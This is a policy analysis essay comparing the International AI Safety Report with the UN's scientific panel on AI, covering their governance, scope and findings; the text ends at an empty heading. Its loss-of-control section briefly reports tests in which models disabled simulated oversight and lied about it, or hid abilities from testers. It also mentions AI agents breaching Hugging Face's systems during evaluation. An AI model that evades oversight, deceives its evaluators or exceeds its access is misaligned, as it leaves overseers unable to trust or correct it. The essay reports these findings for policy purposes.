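# The International AI Safety Report and the UN Scientific Panel on AI: Duplication, Division of Labour and Rivalry

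## What are the two assessments, and why are there two?

The International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) both review the science of artificial intelligence for governments. The Safety Report grew out of a summit that the United Kingdom held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and has appeared in two full editions, in January 2025 and February 2026. The UN Panel is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Its first publication, the Preliminary Report, came out on 1 July 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

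### What a scientific assessment is for

Both bodies produce scientific assessments, which are structured reviews of existing research written to inform policy without prescribing it. The writers separate well-supported findings from weak ones, note where researchers disagree, and present the results in language that officials can use. They run no experiments of their own. In Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states of the UN General Assembly asked the UN Panel for a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The second Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise makes no specific policy recommendations.

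Several delegations asked about recommendations when the UN Panel's co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. Bengio answered that the panel makes none, because they would quickly politicise it and make it hard to stick to the evidence (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript).

Governments commission these reviews partly because few of them could do the work alone. A few companies build the most advanced AI systems and hold much of the data on what those systems can do. Uganda's delegate told the June meeting that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced systems. Governments also face what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave its population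 exposed to serious harm. An assessment cannot remove this dilemma, but it can show officials how much is known at a given date.

There is also a diplomatic reason, since states that disagree about the facts are unlikely to agree on a response. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) cites climate change, biodiversity and radiation as fields where a shared scientific understanding had to come before cooperation but did not guarantee it. Both AI bodies invoke the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, described the Safety Report as "inspired by" the IPCC, and the UN's advisers listed the IPCC among the precedents for the UN Panel.

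Governments need assessments attuned to political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence if their assessments are to be credible. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes this problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The British government began by picking a scientist and giving him editorial control, while the UN began by negotiating terms among all its member states, which took most of a year.

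### From Bletchley to two full editions

At the Bletchley summit, the UK commissioned a "state of the science" report on the risks of advanced AI and asked Bengio to lead it. Pouget and colleagues count 28 countries and the European Union as supporters, while the British government counts 30 nations. Intergovernmental bodies, notably the Global Partnership on AI, were already doing research on AI. But the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had turned attention to the most capable systems, and no international body was reviewing the evidence on those alone.

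In May 2024, Bengio's team delivered the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* to the next summit, in Seoul. An Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from 30 countries, the EU and the UN, commented on drafts and could register dissent, so the UN was involved from the start.

The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed on 29 January 2025, in time for the summit in Paris that February. It covers what general-purpose AI (models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks) can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist to reduce them. The UK agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a long-term international home. A year later the British AI Security Institute was still doing so, together with Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded. The writers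 also publish short Key Updates between full editions.

The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India, with contributions from more than 100 experts. It covers only "emerging risks", defined as those that arise at the frontier of general-purpose AI capabilities, and drops bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Bengio gave two reasons in the foreword: careful analysis is worth more at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN Panel. This is early evidence of how the two bodies relate, and it is odd because the Panel had not yet met.

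### From the Advisory Body to the Preliminary Report

The UN Secretary-General proposed an advisory body on AI in 2020, and it started work in October 2023, a month before the Bletchley summit. These dates don't quite support reading the UN Panel as a late reply to Bletchley.

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. Its first recommendation was to create an international scientific panel that would survey AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties every year. The panel would also write quarterly digests on uses of AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and ad hoc reports on new risks. The Advisory Body advised the panel to partner with other institutions and build on their research, and its examples included the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the scientific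 report that the UK had commissioned.

In the same month, UN member states committed to creating the panel when they adopted the *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation. The Safety Report was no longer mentioned by name, but the Compact said the panel would draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks".

Eleven months of negotiation followed, with Costa Rica and Spain as co-facilitators. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus. It created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where governments discuss AI policy and the UN Panel presents its report. The resolution recalls the Compact, but its paragraphs on the UN Panel contain no instruction to draw on other assessments. Between September 2024 and August 2025, then, a general phrase replaced the reference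 to a named partner, and the operative text of the resolution omitted even that phrase. The resolution neither requires the UN Panel to use the Safety Report nor prevents it from doing so.

An open call for members between 25 September and 31 October 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. The Secretary-General proposed 40 names, and the General Assembly appointed them by a vote in February 2026. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. They met in person in Madrid in April.

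That left less than three months for drafting. Ressa told the General Assembly that the members had "roughly a month to argue this all out", and Bengio said it was clear from the beginning that a first report on this timetable could not be comprehensive. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI therefore called it the *Preliminary Report*. The panel released it on 1 July 2026 and took it to the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers seven domains, from the science of AI to child safety and human rights. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

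The UN Panel has since begun to issue thematic briefs, which are short publications on one subject between annual reports. It announced the first in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That brief dealt with an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Another brief, which the UN Innovation Network (UNIN) listed in November as *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, examines what countries need to benefit from AI.

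### Why the Safety Report did not settle the matter

When UN members negotiated the Compact in 2024, an international assessment of AI, the Safety Report, already existed and had a UN nominee among its reviewers. The Safety Report's design explains much of why they still wanted a second assessment.

Only a few dozen states, most of them rich, backed the International AI Safety Report. The UK had set its procedures unilaterally, as Pouget and colleagues observe, and had given the chair full editorial control. The Advisory Body looked at seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration, and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. Seven countries belonged to all seven initiatives, and every state in the Western European and Others group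 belonged to at least one.

The figure measures participation in political declarations, principles and a treaty negotiation, and a government can stay out of all of these and still send an expert to review a scientific report. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all nominated reviewers for the 2026 Safety Report. Even so, the report lists only 29 nominating countries, while the UN has 193 members. For governments not on the list, even a well-written report was still other countries' work. Brazil's delegate told the June 2026 meeting that the UN is the most legitimate and inclusive forum for global discussion of AI, and Morocco's delegate warned that without common action "closed circles" would decide the rules.

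The interim report's subject was also narrow. It covered only advanced general-purpose AI, leaving out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which were already affecting many people. It also covered only risks, and Ireland's representative on the Expert Advisory Panel recorded a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". The omission of benefits matters more to poorer countries, whose main worry is often that they will miss out on them. India told the UN Panel's co-chairs in June 2026 that risks deserve rigorous study but should not become the sole focus.

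The final reason is that governments had given the Safety Report a mandate of only one year. In the summer of 2024, diplomats could not count on the report continuing after the Paris summit, and Pouget and colleagues, who wanted two reports with different jobs, were still discussing who might host a successor. This reason had weakened by the time the General Assembly voted on Resolution 79/325, because the first full edition was out and work on the second had begun. The UN Panel's FAQ nevertheless contrasts the panel with "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives", a description that no longer fits the Safety Report well. The panel's own future is also less secure than this contrast implies, since the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference continue.

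Of the three objections, the one about time has mostly lapsed, and the one about subject matter now concerns a deliberate choice about the Safety Report's scope. The objection about membership still fully applies. Changing the report's text could not answer it, because it concerns who owns the process.

### Two bodies in a regime complex

Scholars of international relations call this kind of arrangement a regime complex, meaning a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. In AI it includes the OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy states with its own AI principles and expert network; the network of national AI safety institutes; the AI summits that began at Bletchley; and the Global Dialogue. The Safety Report has presented its findings at the summits, and the UN Panel reports to the Global Dialogue.

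No body has authority over both assessments, so none can settle an overlap between them. The General Assembly cannot have a chapter dropped from the Safety Report, and the UK cannot stop the UN Panel from covering frontier risks. Any division of labour has to come from decisions made within each project about its own scope, or from governments that support both and grow tired of paying twice.

### Duplication, complementarity, competition

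Two assessments of one technology can stand in several relations to each other, and diplomats tend to use the words for them loosely.

The two assessments would duplicate each other if they reviewed the same studies on the same question for the same ministries and reached interchangeable findings. Sharing a topic is not enough. The 2026 Safety Report has a section on loss of control, and the UN Panel's September brief is also about loss of control, but the brief concerns an incident from the summer of 2026, months after the Safety Report came out in February.

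The two assessments are complementary only if they do different work and each can use the other's. For example, the Safety Report would leave wider social questions to the UN Panel, and the UN Panel would take its account of frontier capabilities from the Safety Report instead of producing its own. There is some evidence of both. When the UK asked in June 2026 how the UN Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report, Ressa replied that the panel had relied on the report's synthesis of impacts and risks and would cite it. It is harder to say whether the Safety Report will make similar use of the UN Panel's work, because no full edition has appeared since the Preliminary Report.

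Competition is a contest for the same authority, people or money. Governments could quote whichever report suits them, specialists could have time for only one drafting process, or donors could fund one secretariat and turn down the other. A contest over authority is beginning to show in how each side promotes itself. Bengio's foreword to the 2026 Safety Report calls it "the most rigorous assessment" available of AI capabilities and risks. Five months later the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) launched the Preliminary Report as "the first global, independent scientific assessment" of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Money is also a concern. The General Assembly told the UN Secretariat to support the panel within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions, and Bengio asked member states at the June briefing to fund more in-person meetings.

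Duplication, division of labour and rivalry can occur at the same time. Two reports might divide their subject matter without overlap while their secretariats seek funding from the same donors. Reports that cover the same material might not compete if they have different readers and separate budgets.

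## How do their sponsors, members and mandates differ?

The British government put one scientist in charge of the Safety Report, while the UN assigned its assessment to a group of 40. Most of the other procedural differences follow from this. The table compares the arrangements behind the 2026 Safety Report with those behind the UN Panel's Preliminary Report.

| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
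| Sponsor | UK government, after the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly, through Resolution 79/325 |
| Who appoints | The UK chose the chair, who chooses the writers; governments nominate reviewers | The Secretary-General proposes members and the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who writes | A team of over 30 under the chair | The 40 members, in seven working groups |
| Who reviews | Outside specialists, the Expert Advisory Panel, Senior Advisers, companies, civil society | The members themselves |
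| Last word | The chair | The members, by broad consensus |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN staff, under the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| How often | Roughly yearly, with Key Updates in between | Yearly, with thematic briefs in between |
| Main meeting | The AI summits | The Global Dialogue |
| Military AI | No stated exclusion | Outside the mandate |
| Time spent on the 2026 report | About a year | About three months |
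| Length before the references | About 150 pages | 46 pages |

### Choosing the experts

The UK government's principles and procedures for the first versions of the Safety Report gave the chair the final decision on scope, on who joined the writing group and on the content, including its wording. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the Expert Advisory Panel had agreed to these procedures along with the chair, so government nominees had some say in the rules even though they did not pick the team. Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers besides the chair for the 2026 edition, most of them at universities and research institutes in Europe and North America. A chair with this much power can recruit whoever knows a subject best and change the team between editions, but the team's balance depends on one person's judgement.

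UN General Assembly Resolution 79/325 sets rules to balance the panel's membership. The 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General had to recommend them for their expertise in AI and related fields, considering geographical and gender balance and giving "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may add up to three vice-chairs.

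The first panel has 19 women and 21 men, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its membership list covers 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. Russia, Iran, Egypt, Pakistan and South Africa each have a national on the panel, but none of these countries nominated a reviewer for the 2026 Safety Report. For their governments, this may be the most important difference between the two bodies. But nationality is an imperfect measure of where someone's knowledge comes from. Ressa told the General Assembly in June that many members are "hybrids" who live in one country and move between others.

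Three UN bodies reviewed the 2,600 applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The selection criteria were public but broad enough to leave the Secretary-General wide discretion. The same objection would apply more strongly to the Safety Report, because one person picks its writers and no vote follows.

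Because its membership is fixed, the UN Panel cannot add a member when an unfamiliar subject comes up. The resolution allows it to "consult informally with external experts", but this gives them a much weaker role than authorship.

Technology companies take part in both processes, but at different stages. Four of the UN Panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large US technology firms, according to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, and as members they have a direct say in the text. None of the Safety Report's 33 writers lists a frontier model developer as an affiliation, but 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, appear among its reviewers.

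The General Assembly tried to limit the danger by making candidates disclose financial, professional and personal interests at nomination and for as long as they serve. Members have also promised, as UN "experts on mission", to take no instructions from any government or other source. Disclosure informs colleagues of a member's interests but doesn't remove them. The EU's delegate asked in June how the panel manages such conflicts in practice. Ressa mentioned confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents, and said that members raise concerns about undue influence among themselves, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

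### Writing and reviewing

The Safety Report goes through two rounds of comment. Bengio and colleagues first send early drafts to outside specialists, then send a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, the 24 Senior Advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers incorporate comments "where appropriate", so reviewers cannot require them to remove a sentence.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Some of their nominees are academics and others hold public office. In the UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, Brazil's nominee is a computer scientist from the University of São Paulo and Canada's is the country's chief science adviser. Bengio and colleagues state in the 2026 edition that the panel gave "technical feedback only". The nominees are also expected to promote the findings in their own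 countries.

Five of the civil society organisations that reviewed the draft, including SaferAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, also have staff on the writing team, so the review is not wholly external. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, and dozens of researchers from elsewhere commented informally, but the long list of reviewing organisations overstates the number of independent reviewers.

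The General Assembly settled who the UN Panel's members would be but said very little about how they should work. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and so adopted a vague text. The Panel's co-chairs and any vice-chairs have to devise its rules of procedure, whereas a plenary of member states decides them at the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, IPBES.

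Bengio described the members' working method to the General Assembly in June, according to UN Transcripts. The members split into seven thematic working groups after ranking the ones they felt best placed to join. Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. Any member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings. At the Madrid meeting in April, the members added an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to take urgent decisions and handle anything that no group covered.

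Three people from the UN University helped the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with drafting and editing. They answered to the panel on substance and to the university on administration. The panel also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including UNESCO, the ITU and the UN human rights office, but names no outside reviewers.

Neither body gives governments the power of approval that they have at the IPCC, which both cite as a model. IPCC governments help define the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. According to Oweke, developing countries in the UN negotiations wanted a loose channel for government guidance, which richer countries fiercely opposed. Without government approval, both bodies can publish faster than the IPCC, whose cycle takes six or seven years. But a government that has approved a summary will find it awkward to disown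 the findings later, and no government has approved either AI report.

### Two meanings of agreement

The Preliminary Report is a consensus document in a loose sense. According to its disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" among the members, and none of them is expected to endorse every point. (The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where they presumably meant "unanimous".)

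In Madrid the members discussed what to do if one person disagreed strongly enough to hold up the whole report. They decided on a final sign-off, at which each member could read the complete text and accept or refuse it. A refusal would have appeared at the end of the report without stopping publication, so no member had a veto. Nobody refused, but members could sign without endorsing passages they disliked, so the sign-off does not show that they all agreed with every passage.

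Seeking consensus also affects the content. Ressa said that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and she described the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A strong warning in the Preliminary Report carries weight because people from very different countries accepted it. A mild passage is harder to interpret, because the evidence may be thin or the members may have negotiated softer wording.

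The Safety Report does not rest on consensus in this sense. Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it, but according to its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent his views or those of any writer, adviser or supporting government. The 2026 edition also describes the writing team as "jointly" having full discretion over the content, which sounds more collective than the original rules. The two descriptions are compatible if the writers normally settle the text together and Bengio, as chair, decides when they cannot. Contributors are listed because they took part, whether or not they agree with the text, so it would be wrong to cite the report as the shared opinion of 100 experts.

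This arrangement lets the writers describe a dispute without first getting both sides to agree on the wording. Disputes are common in this field. At a February 2026 session on both bodies' work, recorded in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or how to interpret existing research. In his view, a good synthesis also reports mere clues when the risk they point to could be catastrophic. Both reports try to do this, but the UN Panel needs its 40 members to accept the clues it includes.

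### Secretariats and audiences

The Safety Report's secretariat has nine people at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila. The British government owns the copyright, and questions about the report go to its technology department. These ties make the report look British, though they don't give ministers control over the findings.

The UN Panel's secretariat was contentious before it was set up. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donor money, and that governments wanted to keep them away from the substance of the panel's work. Governments were also unwilling to let the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies run the secretariat alone, and their resolution asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including an inter-agency working group on AI. In practice, the head of that office, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, and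 the office's staff hold most of the administrative posts, while other agencies supply rapporteurs. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI maintains that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings.

The Safety Report's timing follows the AI summits, whose hosts and dates change. The UN Panel has a fixed yearly date at the Global Dialogue, which next meets in New York in May 2027. The Panel's co-chairs also brief the General Assembly up to twice a year, where any member state can question them. Delegates from more than two dozen countries spoke at the June briefing. The Safety Report has no equivalent public hearing, and governments comment on it mainly through their nominees during the review.

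Regular hearings give small states access they would not otherwise have. They also expose the panel to requests it cannot meet, such as calls in June for policy recommendations.

### The military exclusion

The UN Panel is not allowed to assess military AI. This exclusion is in the preamble to Resolution 79/325, not in the numbered paragraphs that set out the panel's tasks, and diplomats tightened it during negotiations. The second revision of the draft mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Global Digital Compact. The third revision made non-military AI the focus of the resolution itself. The fourth, dated 17 July 2025, extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and the final text kept those words.

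The members have read the limit strictly. The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI excludes autonomous weapons, military applications, and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain. Yet it lists chemical and biological misuse by non-state actors as a gap in the evidence. The same capability may therefore fall inside or outside the limit, depending on who uses it and for what.

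Cyberattacks raise the same difficulty. In June, Russia's delegate insisted that the panel consider only non-military applications. Bengio replied that the panel had avoided military uses, but that cyber capabilities fell within its remit because criminals or terrorists could also use them. An attack by hackers with ties to a state would be harder to classify as military or non-military.

The Safety Report has no comparable exclusion. Its note on scope does not rule out military uses, and the report discusses evidence that "state-associated groups" use AI tools in cyber operations. However, this edition does not review military AI as a subject and has no section on autonomous weapons or AI in warfare. Neither report gives defence ministries such an assessment.

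### A year against three months

Planning for the 2026 Safety Report began in February 2025, and the report came out a year later. The UN Panel had three months between its first meeting and its report, by its members' count. It held one three-day plenary in person and more than 60 virtual meetings in that time, and most members attended two or three a week. The Panel began with no agreed procedures, and most of its members had never worked together, whereas Bengio's Safety Report team had already produced an interim report and a full edition.

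The difference shows in the texts. The Safety Report runs to about 150 pages before its references. The UN Panel's report covers a wider field in 46 pages and presents much of its evidence in short bullet points. It has 386 references, a long list for a document of that size, but at least a dozen are repeats. One study of machine translation in healthcare appears three times, and the 2026 Safety Report appears twice. This is probably because seven working groups each compiled a bibliography and nobody had time to merge them. The repeats don't make the findings wrong, but outside review tends to catch such errors.

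The UK's delegate asked in June whether the panel would publish its methodology and how panelists and non-panelists had shared the drafting. Bengio had already described the working groups, but neither co-chair said whether a written methodology would follow. Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel would improve its processes by "potentially setting up a mechanism" for consulting experts and stakeholders beyond its members. The panel has more time for its 2027 report, so it could add a proper round of outside review without any change to the resolution.

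## Do the two reports cover the same ground?

The two reports largely cover the same ground. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 Safety Report partly to leave room for the UN Panel, but the Panel's members did not narrow their own work. Their Preliminary Report covers nearly every subject in the Safety Report, usually in a page or less, and adds a good deal that the Safety Report leaves out.

### What the Safety Report dropped

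Bengio and colleagues explain the narrowing in a note on scope. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments singled out dangers at the frontier of AI, such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also recognised wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy. The 2026 edition covers only the frontier dangers and leaves the wider effects to other assessments, of which it names only the UN Panel's.

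The UN Panel briefly covers bias, environmental impacts and privacy, three of the four subjects that Bengio's team cut from the 2025 edition. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) treats privacy and bias mainly as matters of human rights, with a few sentences on each. Energy, water, emissions, minerals and electronic waste share one bullet point and an entry in the list of evidence gaps, and the members give no quantity for any of them. The fourth subject is copyright, and neither report has much on the research about training AI on copyrighted works. The UN Panel mentions copyright twice, once as a legal question that investors in local infrastructure want settled and once in a list of laws that may have to adapt.

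"Emerging risks" also has a loose boundary. The Safety Report focuses on frontier AI but has kept sections on labour markets and human autonomy, where much of the harm comes from ordinary products in wide use. A translator can lose freelance work, or a lonely person can come to depend on a chatbot, even if nobody involved uses the most advanced model. The report classifies such harms as systemic risks, which result from the widespread use of highly capable systems. That category is reasonable, but it means the report covers subjects that a UN panel on AI's social effects was bound to cover too.

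The UN Panel calls general-purpose AI the main topic of its Preliminary Report, so the two reports overlap there. Apart from the military exclusion, the Panel's mandate does not limit which risks it assesses. The Preliminary Report also covers task-specific AI, meaning systems built for one job, such as screening eye scans for diabetic damage. The Safety Report mostly excludes such systems by definition. The Panel finds its best evidence of AI's benefits in these systems, in health, education, science and agriculture, so the difference in scope affects how favourable a picture of AI each report gives.

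### Chapters and domains

The table sets the seven domains of the Preliminary Report beside the matching parts of the Safety Report, with approximate page counts in brackets. The UN Panel's members also wrote a 13-page overview that spans the domains.

| Preliminary Report domain | Matching Safety Report sections | In both | Mainly in the Preliminary Report | Mainly in the Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
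| AI science, advances and trajectories (4) | Chapter 1, on capabilities (28) | Training methods, reasoning models, agents, weak benchmarks | World models | Scenarios and forecasts to 2030 |
| Societal applications (2) | Part of section 1.2 (6 in all) | Uses in medicine, education and research | Agriculture, food security, conditions for success in poorer countries | Little |
| Economic implications (2) | Section 2.3.1, on labour markets (5) | Jobs, wages, productivity, inequality | Growth forecasts, tax, national statistics | Freelance markets, retraining |
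| Security, systems and environment (3) | Sections 2.1.3, 2.1.4 and 2.2 (27) | Cyberattacks, biological misuse, loss of control | Environmental impacts | Chemical misuse, reliability of agents |
| Human rights, information and democracy (3) | Sections 2.1.1 and 2.1.2 (12) | Deepfakes, persuasion | Surveillance, privacy, access to justice | Fraud and scams |
| Flourishing, autonomy and child safety (3) | Section 2.3.2, on autonomy (7) | AI companions, mental health | Languages and cultures, children's rights | Over-reliance on AI output |
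| Management, governance and reliability (3) | Chapter 3, on risk management (50) | Gaps in evaluation, voluntary commitments, open models | National capacity, forums for dialogue | Technical safeguards, developers' safety frameworks, resilience |

The UN Panel's domain on societal applications is the only one with no real counterpart in the Safety Report. In the other six, the reports share at least some subjects but differ greatly in depth. The Safety Report has 50 pages on managing risks, including 15 on current practice and 12 on technical safeguards, while the UN Panel's domain on governance takes up three pages, one of them on open-source AI. A minister could learn from the Preliminary Report that tests of AI systems are unreliable, but the minister's technical staff would need the Safety Report to find out which safeguards exist and how they fail.

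Both reports cover unequal access to AI, but the UN Panel goes further. The International AI Safety Report states that adoption ranges from over half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates to under a tenth in many poorer economies, and that systems perform worse in languages with little training data. The UN Panel treats unequal capacity as a subject in its own right and asks whether a country can build, inspect or adapt the systems it depends on. To show what happens when a country cannot, it cites a study in which machine translation involving Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence meant for a patient.

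But the UN Panel also wrote its own account of frontier AI where the Safety Report was out of date. The domain on security contains a box, almost two pages long, on how well the newest models find flaws in software, based largely on what developers published in April and May 2026. In one example, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, after it brought in advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. In February, the Safety Report could cite only weaker results, such as a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Under a strict division of labour, the UN Panel would have left this update to the Safety Report's team.

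### Loss of control

Bengio's team gives loss of control eight pages. In July the UN Panel gave it one paragraph and some scattered sentences.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment environment that gave them the opportunity. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. Some models could tell when researchers were testing them. But the models usually failed in basic ways or were easy to catch, and they could not sustain long plans. The report concludes that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control. It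 also notes that some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others dismiss such scenarios.

The UN Panel's Preliminary Report does not define the term. It says that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more agency, and that existing oversight cannot manage it adequately because models may hide their abilities or intentions from testers. It adds that companies now use AI to write much of their code, which could speed up progress and make control even harder. The main paragraph cites no research. It also leaves out the Safety Report's points that the systems of late 2025 lacked the necessary capabilities and that experts disagree about whether the danger is real.

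The two accounts are compatible, since neither group thinks that reliable methods of control exist. But someone who read only the Preliminary Report might think the danger was already present, whereas the International AI Safety Report says it depends on further progress.

The reports differ partly because of their dates. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025 and says that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete had doubled about every seven months. Six months later, the UN Panel could use newer data, which showed a doubling time of under five months since October 2024. Lack of space, rather than dates, probably explains why the UN Panel doesn't mention expert disagreement, even though its members describe documenting it as part of their role. On this subject, the UN Panel's consensus text has fewer qualifications than the Safety Report, which had a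 single chair, although Ressa's account of 40 scientists building toward the centre would suggest more hedging.

### Labour markets

Jobs are a better test of whether the findings agree, because both groups gave them serious attention and had similar research to draw on. Both describe the early evidence as mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no relationship between AI and overall employment, while other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also reports effects close to zero in Denmark, and a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations.

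The two groups interpret these results differently. The UN Panel treats the contrast between the American decline and the Danish null result as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. The International AI Safety Report cites a national study, which the UN Panel does not mention, that found no overall effect in the United States either. The contrast may therefore be between young workers and everyone else rather than between two countries. Isolating the effect of institutions would require comparing the same age group in both countries. The UN Panel's inference could still be right, but the two results it cites are not enough to support it. Both groups had access to the underlying findings, so the disagreement comes from their analysis.

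Each report also contains evidence that the other lacks. The International AI Safety Report cites two studies of online freelance markets, one finding that writing jobs fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release and the other that demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%. It also cites an estimate that AI could affect the tasks in around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The UN Panel's report focuses more on the economy as a whole. It compares forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation in which output rises roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. It warns that some companies blame AI for layoffs that have other causes, and that most of the research concerns formal jobs in rich countries and may not apply where two thirds of the world's workers live.

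The two reports mostly agree that economists are divided over AI's long-term effects on work. The International AI Safety Report traces the dispute to whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can, and whether new kinds of work will appear. The UN Panel's report cites a survey of economists and forecasters who disagreed mostly about how labour markets would absorb AI, rather than how fast AI would advance. That survey dates from 2026, after the Safety Report's cut-off.

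The UN Panel's treatment of jobs also shows the risk of quoting from summaries. The body of the Preliminary Report states that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The executive summary changes the figure to "over 60%" of jobs and the starting year to 1945, and does not mention the United States. Officials who read only the summary would repeat as a global finding a claim that the cited study makes only about the United States.

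### Biological and chemical misuse

The two reports differ most in depth on biological and chemical weapons. The International AI Safety Report spends seven pages on whether AI could help someone make such a weapon. It cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make these weapons.

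The International AI Safety Report also gives reasons for doubt. Early trials found that people with AI assistance did little or no better than people with only the internet. A more recent trial found that AI helped substantially, but it used harmless stand-in tasks. The need for equipment, regulated materials and practical skill may still stop a novice, and legal limits and secrecy make better studies hard to run. The report also reviews specialised biological software, and cites a survey of 375 such tools that found only 3% had any safeguards.

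The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI deals with the subject mainly in its list of evidence gaps. Its members write that AI is "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered biological agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. They attribute this to "studies" but cite none. The entry's title also mentions chemical technologies, but its text includes no findings about them.

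Both reports find the same trend and the same uncertainty. The UN Panel's wording is somewhat firmer, because the International AI Safety Report describes a continuing debate about whether AI mainly makes experts more efficient or gives new abilities to people with little knowledge. The military exclusion made this an awkward subject for the UN Panel, but it allowed the members to write more about non-state actors.

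A government would lose little by reading only the Safety Report on biological threats. This comes close to a division of labour, though nobody presents it as one. The UN Panel's report does not refer readers to the relevant section of the 2026 Safety Report. Its only citation on the subject is to a Key Update from October 2025, which the fuller treatment in the 2026 edition had already superseded.

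### Mental health and elections

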